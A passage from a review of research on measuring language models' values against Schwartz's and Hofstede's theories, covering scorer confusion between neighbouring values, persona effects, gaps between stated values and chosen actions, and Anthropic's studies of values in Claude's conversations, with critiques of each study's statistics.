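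ValueLlama correctly judged whether a value was relevant for 90 percent of 200 test items, and whether the item supported or opposed the value for 91.5 percent. Those items came from psychological questionnaires, which express values more plainly than most conversations do. Ye and colleagues also scored 791 blogs and compared their scores with those of an older method that counts value-related words. For the four higher-order values, the two methods' scores for the same value correlated at only 0.04 to 0.09. The researchers count this as support because the correlations are positive, but with 791 blogs, anything below about 0.07 could easily be chance. The correlations may be low because the older method can count any mention of money as a sign of valuing power.

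Ye and colleagues then scored 17 language models on four value theories and checked whether related values correlated across the models. With their method, neighboring values on Schwartz's circle correlated positively and distant ones negatively. With ordinary questionnaires, almost all the correlations were positive, and centering the answers didn't produce the expected pattern. Four pairs of similar values from different theories, such as indulgence and hedonism, had an average correlation of 0.57 with the new method and 0.21 with questionnaires.

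Like other comparisons across models, this one can't show how values are related within a single model. With only 17 models, a correlation also has to exceed about 0.48 to be clearly different from zero. But the main problem is that the pattern could come from ValueLlama instead of the models it scores. Ye and colleagues suggest that ValueLlama learned how values correlate during its training, and that this made its scores more coherent. They present this as an advantage, and it may be one for measuring a single value, but it is a serious flaw for testing the circle.

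The researchers also used the scores to predict which models were safer on a benchmark of harmful requests. The best accuracy was 86 percent with their method and 57 percent with questionnaires, though accuracy varied widely between tests for both. The comparison favors their method because it scored answers to prompts from the same benchmark.

Hofstede's dimensions predicted safety better than Schwartz's values did. Predicted safety was higher for models that scored higher on long-term orientation, and lower for those that scored higher on masculinity, Hofstede's term for a preference for competition and success. This doesn't make his theory a better account of models' values, because he has six dimensions while Schwartz has ten values, and with so few models, a prediction based on more scores is more likely to pick up chance patterns.

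### When a scorer confuses neighboring values

A scorer that often mistakes tradition for conformity will make the two seem related even if they aren't. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) measures such errors with 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values. ValueLlama and GPT-4.1-mini supplied the reference labels, and the test includes only texts on which the two models agreed. The models agreed on just 34 percent of the 43,165 texts both had labeled, so the test consists of unusually clear cases.

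Twenty language models then named the main value in each text. On average, they chose the reference label 68.3 percent of the time and included it in their top three 89.2 percent of the time. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, chose the reference label 85.9 percent of the time. Neighboring values accounted for 50.9 percent of the errors and opposite values for only 6.4 percent. If each model had made the same number of errors but assigned the same wrong labels at random, neighboring values would have accounted for 24.4 percent.

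Many of the errors went mainly one way:

| Value in the text | Value the models named | How often | Reverse error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |

The prompt may explain some of this. The models saw only the names of the values, and "benevolence" ordinarily means kindness to anyone, whereas Schwartz limits it to people one is close to. The texts are also ambiguous. Two people labeled each text using a guide to Schwartz's definitions, and they chose the same value only 62.4 percent of the time. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the models scored only slightly higher, at 70.6 percent, on the 611 texts where both people had confirmed the reference label.

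These errors can create a circle from nothing. Suppose ten values are completely unrelated across a large group of models. A scorer labels 69 percent of the evidence for each value correctly, assigns 8 percent to each neighbor and spreads the other 15 percent evenly over the remaining values. These are roughly the average error rates in the Russian study. After centering, the scores correlate as follows:

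| Steps apart on the circle | Correlation from confusion alone | Ideal circle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| 2 | −0.15 | 0.31 |
| 3 | −0.16 | −0.31 |
| 4 | −0.16 | −0.81 |
| 5 | −0.16 | −1 |

With enough respondents, a map of these correlations would put all ten values in Schwartz's order, and it could match his model well on measures that rescale the map. That match would be misleading, because the correlations stop falling once values are two steps apart. Researchers who score text should therefore check whether opposite values correlate more negatively than values three steps apart.

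Even that check may fail with a scorer like ValueLlama, which can judge one statement against every value. If it treats praise for old customs as opposition to stimulation, it will also produce negative correlations between opposing values. *Beyond Independent Labels* shows how a program can supply the structure. When the researchers built Schwartz's order into their value detector, its labels fitted the circle better but were no more accurate overall.

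Confusing one value with another can also distort a value profile. Across the 20 models, Chetvergov and colleagues found that the errors overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.0. The size of the distortion depends on the scorer. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labeled 80 percent of the universalism texts as benevolence, so a researcher who used it would find very little universalism, even in texts that express it.

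### Replies that fit people's own values

Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, avoided this kind of labeling by measuring people's values and asking them how closely replies matched their own thoughts. They took 104 requests from chatbot conversations, Reddit posts about personal conflicts and letters to the advice column Dear Abby. GPT-4o wrote five replies to each, 520 in all. About 46 people rated each reply on a six-point scale, and all 681 participants also completed the 21-item portrait questionnaire. A reply became an item for benevolence, for example, if its ratings had a correlation of at least 0.3 with the raters' benevolence scores.

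The researchers had first tried this check on samples from two existing datasets. Only 5 percent of the items in one and 10 percent in the other matched their original value labels. Han and colleagues attribute the mismatches to annotators' stereotypes. Another cause is probably that people agree with a text for many reasons. Even when a text clearly expresses tradition, readers' agreement with it may correlate only weakly with how much they value tradition.

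Some items in the new benchmark probably passed by luck. Of the 5,200 possible pairings of a reply with a value, 549 had a correlation beyond ±0.3. With 46 raters per reply, about 220 would do so even if the replies had nothing to do with values. The items for each value were consistent across models, with a Cronbach's alpha between 0.76 and 0.96, though models that differ only in how readily they agree would also produce a high alpha.

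Han and colleagues then asked 44 models to rate how similar each reply was to their own thoughts. Most models scored highest on benevolence, security and self-direction and lowest on power, achievement and tradition. Larger models generally had more distinct priorities than smaller ones in the same family. These results are still ratings, since the models didn't write the replies.

The high score for security may depend on the setting. *ValueCompass* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025) asked five models and 112 people about values in health care, education, public services and writing with AI. People often endorsed "national security", while the models largely rejected it. In requests for personal advice, security probably has more to do with keeping someone safe.

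Personas exaggerated differences between groups. When GPT-4o answered as a man, it scored 0.51 points higher on conformity and 0.58 higher on tradition than when it answered as a woman. In the European Social Survey, men scored 0.02 higher than women on conformity and 0.11 lower on tradition. The gap in hedonism between left-wing and right-wing personas was 0.74 points, compared with 0.03 among people.

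Prompting models to prioritize a value also had uneven effects. Prompting GPT-4o to prioritize benevolence raised its benevolence score by only 0.11 points but its security score by 1.08. Han and colleagues conclude that the model lacks a deep understanding of benevolence. That seems too strong, because GPT-4o may already have rated benevolent replies so highly that its score had little room to rise.

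### Stated values and chosen actions

A model can endorse a value and then choose an action that goes against it. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, looked for such contradictions using 56 values from Schwartz's work and 132 settings, each pairing one of 12 countries with one of 11 topics such as work, religion and health. For every value in every setting, they used a language model to write one action that expressed the value and one that went against it, 14,784 in total. They then prompted seven models to rate their agreement with each value and, in a separate task, to choose between the two actions. They averaged the answers over eight versions of each prompt.

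| Model | Endorsed the value, chose against it | Rejected the value, chose for it | Share of cases mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 626 | 427 | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 802 | 284 | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 903 | 203 | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 415 | 729 | 15.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 497 | 695 | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 789 | 413 | 16.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36 | 1,385 | 19.2% |

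The models' stated values matched their choices in 81 to 86 percent of cases. If a model endorsed values 75 percent of the time in both tasks, but its answers in one were unrelated to its answers in the other, they would match only 62.5 percent of the time. The observed rates were higher, so stated values did help somewhat in predicting choices.

Shen and colleagues describe the gap as substantial, mainly on the basis of a measure called the F1 score, which averaged 0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. As they use it, the score leaves out the cases in which a model supports a value both times:

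F1 = 2R / (2R + M)

Here R is the number of cases in which the model rejects the value in both tasks, and M is the number of mismatches. Suppose a model supports the value in both tasks in 80 of 100 cases, rejects it in both in 6, and gives mismatched answers in 14. Its answers match 86 percent of the time, but its F1 score is only 12 / 26, or 0.46. The researchers acknowledge that the imbalance between "agree" and "disagree" lowers the scores.

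Some of the mismatches may also come from faulty actions. Reviewers from the relevant cultures judged only 88 percent of 90 sampled actions correct, so the error rate in the materials could be nearly as large as the gap. In other cases, the "contradiction" is reasonable. One model endorsed loyalty in a religious setting in the United States but chose to criticize members of its group openly when it disagreed with them, as many loyal people would.

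GPT-4o-mini's F1 score was 0.67 for the United States and 0.47 for the Philippines, and several other models also did worse in African and Asian settings. The study didn't compare the models with people, whose behavior also follows their values only loosely. Its design can't test Schwartz's circle, because each choice is between a value and its absence, rather than between two opposing values.

### Values in Claude's conversations

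Scenarios that researchers write may differ from what users ask. In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied real conversations. They started with 700,000 from one week in February 2025, most of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They kept the 308,210 in which Claude's reply depended more on judgment than on facts, then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet name the values each reply expressed.

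The result was a list of 3,307 values. The most common were helpfulness (23.4 percent of the conversations), professionalism (22.9), transparency (17.4), clarity (16.6) and thoroughness (14.3). The researchers grouped all the values into five categories: practical, epistemic (about knowledge), social, protective and personal. Practical and epistemic values made up more than half of the total. All of Schwartz's values had some equivalent on the list, but his theory has no obvious place for clarity or analytical rigor.

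The study defines values much more broadly than Schwartz does. It counts any consideration about what is good or right that seems to influence a reply, so "historical accuracy" qualifies even if it matters only in conversations about history. Huang and colleagues find that some values, such as helpfulness and transparency, are fairly constant across tasks, and they compare these with Schwartz's idea that values hold across situations. But helpfulness may be constant because users nearly always want help.

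Users' requests also shape the results. Claude expressed "healthy boundaries" unusually often in relationship advice and "human agency" in discussions of technology ethics. When users stated a value, Claude expressed the same one in 20.1 percent of cases where it supported that value, but in only 1.2 percent where it strongly resisted. A high count for a value may therefore reflect what people ask for, and it doesn't show which value Claude prioritizes when two conflict.

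Claude strongly resisted the user in 3.0 percent of the conversations. These cases are more informative about its priorities because its reply goes against what the user wants. Most seem to have involved requests for harmful or unethical content, and Claude often expressed values such as harm prevention. They show that its helpfulness has limits, but they reveal little about ordinary trade-offs, such as between a user's independence and family duties.

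Anthropic is studying its own product and using its own model to label the values. Human reviewers agreed with 98.8 percent of the labels in a sample, but a reviewer who sees a plausible label may accept it without thinking of others that would fit equally well. Claude may also be biased toward finding helpfulness in its own replies, as the researchers acknowledge. They published the list of values and their frequencies, but outsiders can't check the labels against the conversations, which are private.

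### From 3,307 values to four axes

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, looks for a simpler structure in this long list. Researchers first merged the 3,307 values by hand into 339. They then sampled 309,815 conversations that called for judgment, divided equally among three models and 20 languages, and had Claude mark each of the 339 values as present or absent. After controlling statistically for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, they looked for groups of values that tended to appear together. This produced four axes:

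| Axis | Values at the first end | Values at the second end | Languages closest to each end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference and caution | Accommodation, respect for preferences | Responsible guidance, harm reduction | Arabic; English |
| Warmth and rigor | Encouragement, positive framing | Accuracy, transparency | Hindi and Arabic; English and Russian |
| Depth and brevity | Nuance, critical thinking | Brevity, compliance | English; Arabic |
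| Candor and execution | Honesty, intellectual humility | Results orientation, optimization | Dutch; Indonesian |

The axes account for 15 percent of the variation that remains after the controls. Four labels out of 339 would account for about 1 percent if every label had equal weight, so the axes capture a real pattern in the labels, but they leave most of the variation unexplained.

Only two of the axes are true oppositions, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, a news report on the study. More deference tended to come with less caution, and more warmth with less rigor. The same conversation could show both depth and brevity, or both candor and execution.

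The models differed modestly, with Sonnet 4.6 leaning toward deference, warmth and brevity, and Opus 4.7 toward caution, depth and candor. On the first axis, which runs from deference to caution, Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 standard deviations from the average on the deferential side, and Opus 4.7 was 0.24 on the cautious side. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the models did not differ.

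Anthropic's published averages suggest that Opus 4.6 leans more toward rigor than Opus 4.7, although Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 as the model that leans most that way. Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.17 toward warmth and Opus 4.6 averaged 0.10 toward rigor. Since the three samples were the same size and their overall average is zero, Opus 4.7 should average only about 0.07 toward rigor. Anthropic also notes that the profiles match how its staff and users describe the models. The Decoder points out that a match with the company's own descriptions is not an independent check.

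Differences between languages could matter in practice. In Anthropic's example, two people ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of how good it is. The differences could come from uneven training data or different norms of politeness, and some could come from the labeling, which Sonnet 4.6 did. Anthropic checked for a labeling effect with 800 conversations translated into eight languages but couldn't rule it out.

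The controls reduce the influence of users but don't remove it. Two people with the same task, topic and stated values can still differ in tone, age or profession. People who choose Opus 4.7 may also differ from those who choose Sonnet 4.6.

None of the four axes closely matches either of Schwartz's oppositions. The nearest is candor and execution, because results orientation resembles achievement and Schwartz's older survey counted honesty as part of benevolence. But Schwartz contrasts one's own success with the welfare of others, whereas Claude is usually pursuing the user's success. Warmth resembles benevolence, but its opposite here is rigor, which has no clear place on the circle. Deference somewhat resembles conformity, and caution somewhat resembles security, but Schwartz's theory treats conformity and security as neighbors rather than opposites. No axis contrasts novelty with tradition.

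This doesn't show that Claude's values lack the human structure. Tradition and stimulation may vary mostly with the topic and what users value, and the controls remove that variation. The labeling may also have shaped the axes, as with the five model-derived factors, because Sonnet 4.6 probably marks words with similar meanings together, such as "warm" and "encouraging".

When different models get the same request, differences between their users can't explain differences between their responses. In a separate study, researchers at Anthropic generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which values conflict and scored models' responses from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favoring it). In one scenario, where equal access conflicted with the health of a business, Claude Opus 4's response strongly favored fairer pricing, while GPT-4.1's emphasized profit. Researchers could also use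 such scenarios to test Schwartz's circle by scoring each response on all his values. They would need a separate judge for each value so that a high score on one couldn't lower the score on its opposite.
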